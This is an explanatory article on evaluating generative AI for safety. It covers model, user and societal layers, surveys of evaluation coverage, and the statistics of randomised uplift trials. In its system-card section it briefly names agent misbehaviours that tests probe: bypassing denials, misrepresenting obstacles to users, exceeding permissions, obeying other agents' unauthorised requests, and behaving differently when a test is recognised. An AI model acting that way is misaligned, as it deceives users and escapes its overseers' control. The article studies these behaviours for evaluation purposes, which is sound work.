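# Evaluating AI beyond the model: effects on users and on society

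## The three levels at which an AI system can be evaluated

Evaluating an AI system means measuring how well it performs or what effects it has. Safety evaluation is the part that deals with harm. Much of it now concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video and includes the large language models behind chatbots. Developers usually release more than a trained model. Before release, they often train the model further for particular purposes and add filters that block some requests and answers. Another company may then build the result into a product with its own interface, instructions and customers.

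Most AI evaluations are model-level tests, which do not measure a human participant's performance, beliefs or wellbeing. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a way of scoring the answers, are usually of this kind. So is red teaming, or adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. The developer reports the results in a system card, a document published with the model. It may also compare them with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its own safety policy requires stronger safeguards.

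Results of this kind describe the model. Whether anyone comes to harm also depends on the deployment context, meaning who uses the system, for what, through which product and in what setting. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, builds on this point with a framework of three layers, each of which takes in more context than the last.

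### The layers, and one risk followed through them

At the capability layer, evaluators study only the AI system and its technical parts. They mostly look at outputs, but they can also inspect training data or filters, or measure the energy the system uses to answer a query. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a plain-language summary of the framework, reports that 85.6% of the safety evaluations the team collected were in this layer.

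The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including how it affects them. Evaluation at this layer always needs human participants, whether evaluators observe them in ordinary use, interview them or run experiments. In a randomised user study, researchers randomly assign people to use an AI system or a comparison, then measure the effects on them. Interaction harms build up through repeated use, so evaluators cannot find them by reading a single output. Weidinger and colleagues mention a possible example, Sherry Turkle's 2011 hypothesis that overuse of technology may leave people feeling more isolated, and that the feeling may appear only between sessions.

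The systemic impact layer covers effects on the wider systems in which people use AI, such as an economy, an institution, public debate or the natural environment. The system can be as small as one hospital, which can evaluate at this layer by piloting an AI tool and monitoring what happens to patient care.

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example to show what each layer contributes. At the capability layer, evaluators measure false output. They compare a model's statements with Wikipedia or a fact database, or they use TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats falsehoods it picked up from human writing. But falsehood is a poor guide to whether anyone will be misled, because a generated video of a cat scuba diving fools nobody and a genuine photograph with the wrong caption may fool many people.

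The next level of evaluation measures effects on people. Researchers can ask participants to tell synthetic items from real ones, or compare the beliefs of people who have seen generated text with the beliefs of people who have not. The results will vary with what people already think, how far they trust the source, and how the product marks generated content. Marking can also mislead, as Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020: when some items carry a warning label, people rate the unlabelled ones as more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues want researchers to test whether generative AI produces the same effect.

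Besides misleading individuals, AI output may damage the sources of knowledge that everyone shares. In May 2023 a generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market briefly dipped. The lasting damage from such episodes depends on factors outside the model and its users, such as whether fact-checkers exist and whether the public listens to them. Researchers can study this damage by tracking trust in the media across a population, the amount of synthetic material in public sources, or whether people stop contributing to those sources. For example, Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023) compared activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in places with different levels of access to an AI system.

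### Accidents in which every part works

The reasoning behind the framework comes from safety engineering, the discipline that tries to prevent accidents in spacecraft, chemical plants and other hazardous systems. *Engineering a Safer World*, by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, disputes the field's common assumption that reliable parts make a safe whole. Its first example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's landing legs unfolded during the descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected. But the software engineers had been told to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown, so their program shut off the descent engines too early and the craft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

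This accident illustrates Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that something meets its stated requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably while releasing poison into the neighbourhood.

A chatbot could cause a similar accident. A model might answer a question about a painkiller with the correct adult dose, then say in the next sentence that the dose is for adults. If a phone app shows only the first line of each answer to keep the screen readable, a parent could read that line and give the dose to a child. The model would pass a benchmark of medical accuracy, and the app might well pass a usability check, but combining them creates the hazard.

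The analogy is looser in one respect. Leveson defines failure against requirements, so where nobody has stated or assumed any, nothing counts as a failure. The lander's engineers had a specification for each part, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it, so "works as designed" is much vaguer. If anything, this makes it more important to look at use, since the model-level test has no complete specification to check against. Still, a lost spacecraft proves only that tests of parts can miss a hazard, and engineering cases cannot show how often that happens in AI systems.

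Such work can be useful even if nobody foresees every interaction. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts are tightly linked and interact in complex ways. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) call this too pessimistic, because a ship can carry lifeboats even though nobody has predicted every way it might sink. Likewise, it is useful for an evaluator to learn that users act on medical answers without checking them, even if the evaluator can't list which answers will be wrong.

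In 2019, drawing on research on fairness in machine learning, Andrew Selbst and colleagues gave a related warning against abstracting a system from its social setting. Weidinger and colleagues cite them for the observation that the technology needs both people and machines to work as intended, and again for the point that using a test outside its original setting may do more harm than good. Developers typically train hate-speech classifiers on exchanges between two people, for example on social media, and have very little data on how hate speech arises between a person and a machine. Such a classifier will still score a chatbot conversation, but it is unclear what the score means.

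### From capability to harm, in numbers

Some invented figures show how context changes a risk. Suppose that a million people each ask a chatbot one question about combining medicines. Let *a* be the share of these questions to which the model can give a dangerously wrong answer, as skilled testers would establish by probing it alone. Let *o* be the chance that a user who asks such a question in their own words obtains that answer, *c* the chance that a user who has obtained it acts on it, and *N* the number of users. If the links are independent, the expected number of people who act on dangerous advice is

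*N* × *a* × *o* × *c* = 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1,000.

The table changes one link at a time and holds the others at their starting values.

| Change | New value | People who act on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,000 |
| The developer halves the share of questions open to a dangerous answer | *a* = 0.1 | 500 |
| Users describe their situation more vaguely | *o* = 0.3 | 3,000 |
| The product urges users to ask a pharmacist first | *c* = 0.01 | 200 |
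| Ten times as many people use it | *N* = 10,000,000 | 10,000 |

Only the developer's change would alter the result of the model-level test. For useful abilities, a gap similar to the one between *a* and *o* exists between potential capability and realised capability. Potential capability is the best performance a model gives when skilled evaluators test it on its own, and realised capability is the performance that actual users reach with it.

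Real links are rarely independent. Users may trust a model more if it makes fewer dangerous errors. If they then act on its remaining bad answers twice as often, *c* rises to 0.1 and the total returns to 1,000, cancelling the benefit of the developer's improvement. Differences between users also matter. Suppose one user in ten describes symptoms badly and also trusts the machine, with *o* at 0.55 and *c* at 0.41, while for everyone else *o* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.01. An evaluator who measured each link separately in a random sample of users would still report averages of 0.1 and 0.05 and predict 1,000 people. The true figure would be 4,600, nearly all of them from the small group.

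A chain may also not be the right model. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, argues that modeling accidents as a sequence of events works well for relatively simple systems and for failures of physical parts, but less well for newer kinds of system. AI systems have feedback loops that a chain leaves out. For example, the opinions of the workers who label data for a developer feed back into what the model does. The sum above also counts people one by one, so it misses some systemic impacts. If many writers rely on the same model and their work grows more alike, writing as a whole loses variety, even though each writer may be better off.

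### What the framework leaves open

Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the layers by importance or require evaluators to work through them in order, from tests of the model to studies of society. While one team inspects a new model's training data, another can already study how a comparable technology affected employment. Researchers can forecast harm to society before a system's release, but they can observe it only after people have started using the system.

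The boundaries between the layers are also "a matter of degree", as Weidinger and Isaac put it. A red-teaming session gives evidence about capability if the evaluator records what the model produced, and about human interaction if the evaluator records how much trouble the tester had in getting it. The layer a test belongs to therefore depends on what the evaluator measured, not on whether a person took part.

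*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) uses two levels instead of three. The first is the base system, a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application, for which the paper lists seven categories of impact, from bias to environmental cost. The second is people and society, with five categories, including labour and creativity and the concentration of authority. The two schemes place some items differently. Solaiman and colleagues put the labour of data workers and content moderators under the base system, because an evaluator can examine it without knowing how the model will be used. Weidinger and colleagues put harm to the people who label data under the human interaction layer, because those people are exposed to what the model produces. The placements differ because Solaiman and colleagues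 sort by whether the evaluator needs a context of use, while Weidinger and colleagues sort by what the evaluator studies.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a long review from Stanford, differs from the DeepMind scheme in a more troublesome way. It also uses three levels, which it calls model, human and societal, but it assigns some evaluations to different levels than DeepMind would. The review defines the human level by how people experience a model, and includes in it benchmarks of stereotypes, a safety test of 11,435 multiple-choice questions, and attempts to break a model's safeguards with crafted prompts. None of these needs a participant, so all would fall in the capability layer of Weidinger and colleagues' DeepMind scheme. The review also places an experiment comparing tutors with and without an AI assistant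 at the societal level, whereas in the DeepMind scheme it is mainly a study of human interaction. A developer who claims to have evaluated a model "at the human level" could therefore have run a study with several hundred people or a test with no participants.

### Whether "sociotechnical" is too broad to guide a test

The DeepMind framework and much of the policy writing around it rely on the word "sociotechnical", but a sceptic may doubt that the word gives evaluators any practical guidance. Chen and Metcalf concede much of this in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief from the research institute Data & Society. They note that official documents sometimes leave the term undefined or define it as the interaction between technology and society, which is accurate but banal.

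They reply that the word names an empirical method, and they illustrate it with the research the word came from. After the Second World War, the owner of a large British coal mine brought in machinery that should have raised output per worker, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute watched and interviewed the miners. They found that the men had worked in small, stable teams, each responsible for its own tunnel and paid by the weight of its coal. The new machines needed many workers at once and broke up the teams, a problem that tests of the machines alone would not have revealed.

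The Tavistock case shows that the method can find a cause, but it doesn't provide general instructions. The layers offer more guidance because each calls for a different measurement. Weidinger and colleagues sketch these measurements for dangerous biological information, which is relevant to catastrophic risk, the risk of mass casualties or comparably severe and lasting damage to society. At the capability layer, evaluators check whether the model can output the information. At the human interaction layer, they estimate how likely people are to follow dangerous instructions by accident, or how difficult it would be for someone with bad intentions to use them. At the systemic impact layer, they model how a new biological hazard might spread. Evaluators can study the human interaction layer by measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than the same kind of person can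 do with other available tools. Because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, participants work on a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one.

Identifying what to evaluate does not ensure that a test measures it well. Blodgett and colleagues (2021), whom Weidinger and colleagues cite, examined tests that measure harmful stereotyping through associations between words, and found that some of the word pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". A test with that flaw lacks construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Even a sound measure may lack external validity, the degree to which its result holds for other people, tasks, settings and models. Scepticism about the systemic impact layer also remains partly justified, because "the wider system" might mean one clinic or a national labour market, and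 the framework leaves that choice to the evaluator.

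## Finding out which levels a body of safety evidence covers

The three layers can also serve as a checklist for existing evidence. An auditor can assign each evaluation in a set to a layer and see which layers have few or no evaluations. The set might be the tests in one system card or everything published about one risk. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to more than 200 evaluations.

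### How Google DeepMind's survey worked

The team began with a list of harms in six areas, from toxic output to economic and environmental damage. An auditor needs such a list to notice which tests are missing. The team then searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organisations, combining the names of harms and well-known models with words like "audit" and "impact assessment". They also went through developers' system cards, followed citations, and asked machine-learning researchers to send anything the search had missed.

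Rauh and colleagues' survey included only publications from January 2018 to 15 December 2023 that contained an evaluation and reported results for a generative AI system. An evaluation could be either a set of inputs with a metric or one application of a method, such as a red-teaming exercise or a study of people using a system. Researchers already had tests for harmful video, but the team found none that anyone had applied to a generative system, so the survey contains no video evaluations. An empty cell in such a survey therefore doesn't always mean that nobody knows how to measure the harm.

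The team then labelled each evaluation by method, risk area, layer and modality (text, image, audio or video). They recorded the modality of both the test and the model, because people can run a text-only test on a model that also produces images.

Most of the evaluations assessed the model's output in isolation, which Rauh and colleagues call the "context gap". This fits Weidinger and Isaac's figure of 85.6% for the capability layer. The gap varied by risk area. Studies of users and of society were more common for socioeconomic and environmental harms and for threats to human autonomy, although these areas had few evaluations of any kind. Tabulating layers against risk areas is useful because a single total would hide this variation.

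These results now belong to history. The search covered only English-language publications and ended in December 2023, several generations of models ago.

### What later surveys count

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that benchmarks make up around 40% of Anthropic's tests of biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Epoch AI sorts the tests by method and defines benchmarks as closed-ended questions with automatic grading. Such tests always fall in the capability layer, so each percentage is a minimum for that layer's share. The remaining tests could be anything from red teaming to trials with people.

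A much larger survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely from third parties. The researchers scored this material on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. A score of 0 means no reported evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 enough detail for a reader to understand the result in context.

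Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. The release reports alone seem to score even lower, at about 0.56 when their quarterly averages are weighted by the number of models. But part of the difference between developers and third parties probably comes from the sampling. The survey included release reports because a model had come out, and scored them zero on every topic they left out. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for the topics, and a paper about bias in language models will naturally describe its bias test in detail.

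The table shows average scores for release reports in the same quarter of four successive years.

| Quarter | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2022 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Q3 2023 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Q3 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Q3 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

Environmental reporting has clearly fallen. Reuel and colleagues also describe a decline in bias reporting, but most of that loss is recovered in the last quarter, and the mix of developers differs each quarter. Comparisons within one company are better evidence. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Release reports have rarely covered labour at any time, with 15 of the 186 (8.06%) doing so.

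None of this shows how much testing was done at each layer. Reuel and colleagues took their seven topics from the base-system level of Solaiman and colleagues' scheme and deliberately left out the level of people and society. A developer could have run ten large studies of how its chatbot affects users' trust without raising its score. The scores also measure what developers disclose about their tests, so describing a poor test in full can still raise a score.

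### Why developers mostly test the model

The survey is more helpful on motives. In September 2025 Reuel and colleagues held ten interviews with people involved in developing or evaluating models, or in governing the organisations that make them. One interviewee from a company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". They also said that the company downplays bias in the current political climate. Another said that businesses concentrate on toxic output because they already treat it as a risk to their reputation. A third said that companies stay quiet about their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad.

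Ten interviews are a small sample, and the questions were about social-impact evaluation in general, not whether to recruit participants. But the same pressures plausibly discourage user studies, which take time and money and may produce an embarrassing result that no regulator asked for.

Evaluations also neglect effects on users and society for practical reasons. Automated benchmarks are familiar to AI practitioners, as Rauh and colleagues point out, and developers on tight schedules tend to reuse existing tests. Outside evaluators can query a model through its public interface but often can't obtain its training data or filters. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks are also the only tests whose results people can easily compare across companies and over time. Some of the neglect is reasonable, because the developer of a general-purpose model often knows little about the settings in which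 other companies will use it. A hospital or school may be better placed to study the effects, but it may assume the developer has already done so.

### Rules for the hard cases

An auditor needs rules for assigning evaluations to levels, because many evaluations involve people without measuring anything about them. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) proposes treating safety evaluations like any other scientific experiment and asking what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. The answer to the first question determines the evaluation's level.

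If a developer pays a hundred people to judge whether a model's answers are harmful, the test belongs to the capability layer, because the raters are there to measure the model. Replacing them with an automatic classifier would change the test's accuracy, but it would still measure the model's answers. If the developer instead measured how distressed the raters became, they would be the subjects, and the evaluation would belong to the human interaction layer.

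Similarly, red teaming covers the human interaction layer only if the evaluator recorded the testers' effort or success as well as the model's output, for example the hours each tester needed or the share of beginners who made any progress. The "attack success rate" in many reports is usually the share of prompts that worked, so it does not count as evidence about human interaction.

Tests that use conversations with a simulated user are easier to assign to the wrong level, because they resemble real use. They have become more prominent as developers have recognised the limits of single-prompt tests. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published recommendations for such tests. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its central warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth".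 Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals the intention. Anthropic therefore recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. If the tested model gives one inappropriate reply, it fails the entire conversation.

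A simulated user tests the model better, but this is still a model-level test because a simulated user can't lose savings or become convinced of anything. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines all safety evaluations by the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?", so by its definition they never measure effects on the user.

*CompanionSafe* (2026) is an elaborate test of chatbots that act as companions. One language model plays a user and presses for a particular kind of harmful behaviour, the tested model plays the companion but isn't told what the test is about, and another model judges the result. The researchers generated 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven, so they can compare how often a companion misbehaves in short and longer exchanges. The 5,200 dialogues provide no direct evidence about whether a lonely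 person grows dependent on the companion, which is a question for the human interaction layer.

Records of real use can also belong to either the capability layer or the human interaction layer. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes checking how models behave in production, that is, while doing real work for users. These checks are useful because a model may recognise a test and act differently. In one study, OpenAI found that some models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, although the models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in production. If the evaluator records only what the model did, the evidence belongs to the capability layer, even when the users are real. It belongs to the human interaction layer once the evaluator measures what happened to those users.

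### The rules applied to recent system cards

OpenAI lists five kinds of failure tested under "alignment" (whether a model behaves as intended) in the system cards for its GPT-6.2 models. The table codes these five and, for contrast, an exercise with human experts described in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The codes come from applying the rules above, not from the companies.

| Test | What the evaluator measures | Layer |
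|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2: circumventing restrictions | Whether agents bypass explicit denials or attack systems outside their task | Capability |
| GPT-6.2: misleading users | Whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles that stopped them finishing a task | Capability |
| GPT-6.2: improper actions | Whether agents act destructively, expose sensitive data or exceed their permissions | Capability |
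| GPT-6.2: unauthorised coordination | Whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents | Capability |
| GPT-6.2: behavioural requirements | Whether models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for their behaviour | Capability |
| Mythos 5.2: expert exercise | The quality of the work that experts produce with the model | Human interaction |

All five tests on OpenAI's list are at the capability layer, with none at the human interaction or systemic impact layers. This tally covers only these alignment tests, and a full audit would code the rest of the cards in the same way. Two of the test names could mislead a hurried auditor. "Misleading users" records whether the model misrepresents something, not whether anyone believes it, so it is not a study of users. "Unauthorised coordination" involves several agents but does not measure any effect on an institution or an economy.

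The Mythos exercise had 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders scored the resulting reports. Under the coding rules, the graders are instruments and the participants are subjects, so the exercise belongs to the human interaction layer.

Whether it counts as one evaluation or two depends on the unit of counting, which the auditor should fix in advance. Under Rauh and colleagues' definition, each application of a method is one evaluation, however long it takes. *CompanionSafe* likewise counts once, despite its four lengths.

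### What a count can prove

Empty cells in an audit are usually more informative than full ones. Rauh and colleagues found 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity harms, but 23% of them measured bias through associations between binary gender and occupation. They warn that the number of evaluations cannot show how well a risk is covered, although a complete absence does indicate that evaluators have no ready-made tool. In a single system card, an empty cell means only that the developer reported no such test, and it may have run one without publishing the result.

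A tally also gives every evaluation the same weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that fifty benchmarks each estimate the same risk to users, and that the error of each estimate has a variance of 1, variance being a measure of how widely the errors spread. If the errors were independent, averaging the fifty would cut the variance to 0.02. But the benchmarks have a source of error in common, because none of them includes what users do with the answers. If the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, the average of *n* benchmarks has a variance of

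*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*.

With *ρ* at 0.6 and *n* at 50, this comes to 0.608, and even with a thousand benchmarks it would stay above 0.6. A single user study with an error variance of 0.5 would then be more accurate than the fifty benchmarks combined.

A weak user study can also be worth less than the benchmarks. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes results from the expert exercise, in which 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. The exercise fills a cell that many audits would leave empty, but these answers are poor evidence of uplift because they are participants' guesses about work they did not attempt, not a comparison with people who worked without the model. An audit therefore needs another column, next to the layer,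 for the claim that each test can support.

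## Designing a randomised study of people using AI

A randomised user study compares people who attempt a task with AI to a second group who attempt it without AI, rather than relying on guesses like those in Anthropic's expert exercise. Chance decides who joins which group, so the groups differ on average only in their access to AI. A gap between their results that is too large to be luck is therefore evidence that the access caused it. Researchers in medicine, economics and psychology have used such experiments, called randomised controlled trials, for decades.

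Two works discuss what changes when a randomised trial tests an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts practices from older fields into 33 guidelines, though nobody has yet checked whether following them improves a study. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about trials they had run or were running, on subjects from biological risk to software engineering. Only one of the 16 worked for an AI company, so the interviews show less about how developers run their own trials.

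### The question and the comparison

An experiment needs a more specific question than "Does AI help?" The word "uplift" is also ambiguous. *Principles and Guidelines* points out that OpenAI has used it for changes between model versions instead of changes in what people can do. The guidelines include a template for stating a result: among these people, doing this task, access to this AI system changed this outcome by this much, compared with this alternative, over this period. A research team can fill in everything except the amount before recruiting anyone.

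For an invented study of novices and computer security, the sentence might read, "Among adults with no security training, two days' access to a chatbot changed the share who broke into a practice network by __ percentage points, compared with people who had a search engine." Breaking into the practice network is the proxy task.

Deciding what to give the control group, the people without the AI, is harder than it looks. Some of the trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed gave this group only basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or different software. One interviewee mentioned studies of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, who already had code-completion tools before Copilot was released.

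Researchers can measure the total effect of AI by giving the control group no AI, or the added effect of this year's release by giving the control group last year's chatbot. The second comparison may be closer to the decision a developer faces, but repeating it with a new baseline each time can hide a large cumulative change, which another interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. If each of five successive models makes novices 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the one before, no single study will find an alarming increase, but the success rate will be 3.7 times as high after all five.

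### Human alone, AI alone, human with AI

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't does not show how much of the work the AI users did themselves. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues therefore recommend at least three conditions in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). In the first, people work alone or in teams with ordinary tools such as search engines. In the second, the AI system attempts the same task by itself. In the third, people work with the AI through the interface they would use in real life.

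With H, AI and HAI as the average performance in these conditions, they define an uplift ratio and a synergy ratio:

*U* = HAI / H

*S* = HAI / max(H, AI)

*U* is above 1 when people do better with AI than without it. *S* is above 1 only when people and AI together do better than both people alone and AI alone.

Suppose that novices score 40 out of 100 alone, the chatbot scores 80 alone, and novices with the chatbot score 60. Then *U* is 60/40 = 1.5 and *S* is 60/80 = 0.75. The chatbot helped, but the novices would have done better to submit its answer unchanged. They may have asked it for the wrong things or overruled it when it was right. This should concern a safety team, because uplift could rise from 1.5 to 2 with the same model if users learned to leave more of the work to it. A study without the chatbot-alone condition would not reveal this.

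The AI-alone condition has no participants, so it is a model-level test inside a user study. Its result depends on how well the researchers prompt the system, and the researchers need to run it many times because the output varies. It cannot be used for some tasks, such as hands-on laboratory work.

### What a ratio hides

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer *U* as the main measure because it is easy to understand and has no units, but it becomes erratic when few people succeed alone. If nobody in a control group of 50 breaks into the network and one of 50 people with the chatbot does, H is zero and *U* is infinite. They treat an infinite *U* as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny, reasoning that the AI has enabled people to do something they could not do before. But even if the chatbot were useless, a single success among the 100 people would have a 50% chance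 of occurring in the chatbot group. Zero successes in the control group also doesn't prove that people can't do the task alone. If 5% of novices could, a group of 50 would still contain no successes about one time in thirteen.

A ratio also conceals how many more people succeed, as three invented tasks show.

| Task | H | HAI | *U* | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
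| Very hard | 0.5% | 1.5% | 3 | 1 point | 10 |
| Moderate | 20% | 60% | 3 | 40 points | 400 |
| Easy | 50% | 100% | 2 | 50 points | 500 |

The easy task has the lowest ratio but the most extra successes. No success rate can exceed 100%, so when more than a fifth of people already succeed alone, *U* can't reach 5 whatever the AI does. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that regulators demand a review when *U* passes a set value, but such a rule would never apply to tasks of moderate difficulty.

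Ratios from different tasks may not be comparable, even though they have no units. If graders give everyone 20 points for handing something in, scores of 10 and 20 become 30 and 40. The ratio *U* then falls from 2 to 1.33, while the difference stays at 10 points. Researchers should report H, HAI and the absolute difference next to any ratio. Ten extra successes are also more worrying if each one is an epidemic than if each one is a petty fraud.

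### Whom to randomise, and what to measure

Most trials randomise individuals, which works as long as one participant's treatment doesn't affect another's result. But classmates and colleagues share tips, and a control participant who learns a trick from a friend in the chatbot group has received part of the treatment. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends matching the unit of randomisation to the way people influence each other, so that everyone in a class or team gets the AI or no one does.

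Randomising whole teams instead of individuals requires more participants, because teammates tend to get similar results and each extra member adds less information. With teams of *m* people and a correlation *r* between teammates' results, the sample must grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Teams of five with a correlation of 0.1 require 40% more people.

Another way to reduce the number of participants needed is to have everyone work both without AI and with it. Meta did this with 62 of its own staff in a cybersecurity exercise, according to a list of earlier studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. Each person then serves as their own comparison, but they also learn from the first round. If everyone starts without AI, improvement from practice can be mistaken for uplift from AI. Having half the participants start with AI creates another problem, because they carry what it taught them into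 the round without it.

The outcome should be a single measure with construct validity, chosen before the study starts. Construct validity is difficult to achieve with language models because they produce fluent, complete-looking text about almost anything. If graders score written plans for clarity and thoroughness, participants can gain points by pasting in paragraphs they don't understand and couldn't carry out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, describes interviews with people who had run uplift studies. Many of them strongly doubted that planning an attack on paper is a realistic substitute for the real steps.

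In the invented study, the outcome is whether the participant got into the network, so good writing alone cannot improve the result. If a study needs graders, they should use the same scoring rules for both groups and not know who had AI, and the researchers should measure how well the graders agree. Graders can often recognise AI text, so this blinding may fail. Researchers can also ask experts to check whether a sample of high-scoring plans would work.

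Participants will almost certainly know whether they are talking to a chatbot. People in the control group may try harder to match the AI, which shrinks the measured effect, or they may become discouraged, which inflates it. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests giving the control group the same interface with the AI features switched off, so that at least the rest of the software is the same for both groups.

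### How many people

Two probabilities determine the size of a trial. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when none exists, and power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Suppose that 5% of novices break into the network unaided and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 10%. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

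where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, *z*₁ is 1.96 for a significance level of 5%, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. This gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 432,

or about 860 people in all. The squared difference in the denominator makes small effects expensive, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

Few trials are this large. Those discussed in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. With 110 people split evenly between its two groups, the invented study would detect the doubling only about 17% of the time. The observed difference would have to be nearly 10 points, twice the true one, to count as significant, so a small study that does find an effect tends to exaggerate it.

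A study needs fewer people if it measures scores rather than pass-or-fail outcomes. When no earlier results are available, *Principles and Guidelines* advises planning for a difference of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes roughly 100 to 175 people per group. However, fluent text can inflate graded scores.

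### When a study finds no difference

Suppose the team can recruit 100 people per group, and that 5 succeed without the chatbot and 8 with it. The difference is 3 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −4 to +10. The range includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but it also includes a rise of 10 points, which would triple the success rate. The study is therefore too small for a developer to conclude from it that the chatbot gives novices no uplift.

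*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a laboratory study by Anthropic that found no evidence of uplift. The study had eight participants, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. Before the study, the researchers choose a margin, the largest effect they would regard as harmless, and they claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. The usual version uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which means the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely within the margin. With a margin of 5 points, the study of 200 people fails because its 90% interval runs from about −3 to +9, which leaves open whether the chatbot helps. If the study had 1,000 people per group and success rates of 5% and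 5.8%, the interval would run from about −1 to +2.5, and the researchers could claim safety.

A tighter margin requires more participants. If 5% of people succeed with or without the chatbot, a study with 80% power needs about 325 people per group to show that the difference is within 5 percentage points, and about 2,030 to show that it is within 2. Choosing the margin requires a judgement about harm that can't be derived from statistics, and almost any model would pass with a generous margin. Developers should therefore have to defend their margin before they see the data.

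### Control participants who use AI anyway

Participants in the control group of an AI trial may have AI on their phones, whereas patients in the control group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug. One of the practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected cheating to be much more of a problem in AI studies for that reason. Participants may also encounter AI unintentionally, because search engines now show AI-written answers. McCaslin and colleagues mention the attempt to limit the control group to "2023 level online resources", and note that parts of the internet have changed since then.

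The measured effect shrinks when participants don't stick to their assigned group. Suppose the chatbot raises the success rate of anyone who uses it from 5% to 10%, but one in five control participants secretly uses a chatbot and one in ten people in the chatbot group never opens it. The success rates become 6% and 9.5%, so the measured difference falls from 5 percentage points to 3.5, and detecting it at 80% power takes about 910 people per group instead of 432. In a safety study this error is dangerous because it makes the model look less helpful to attackers than it is.

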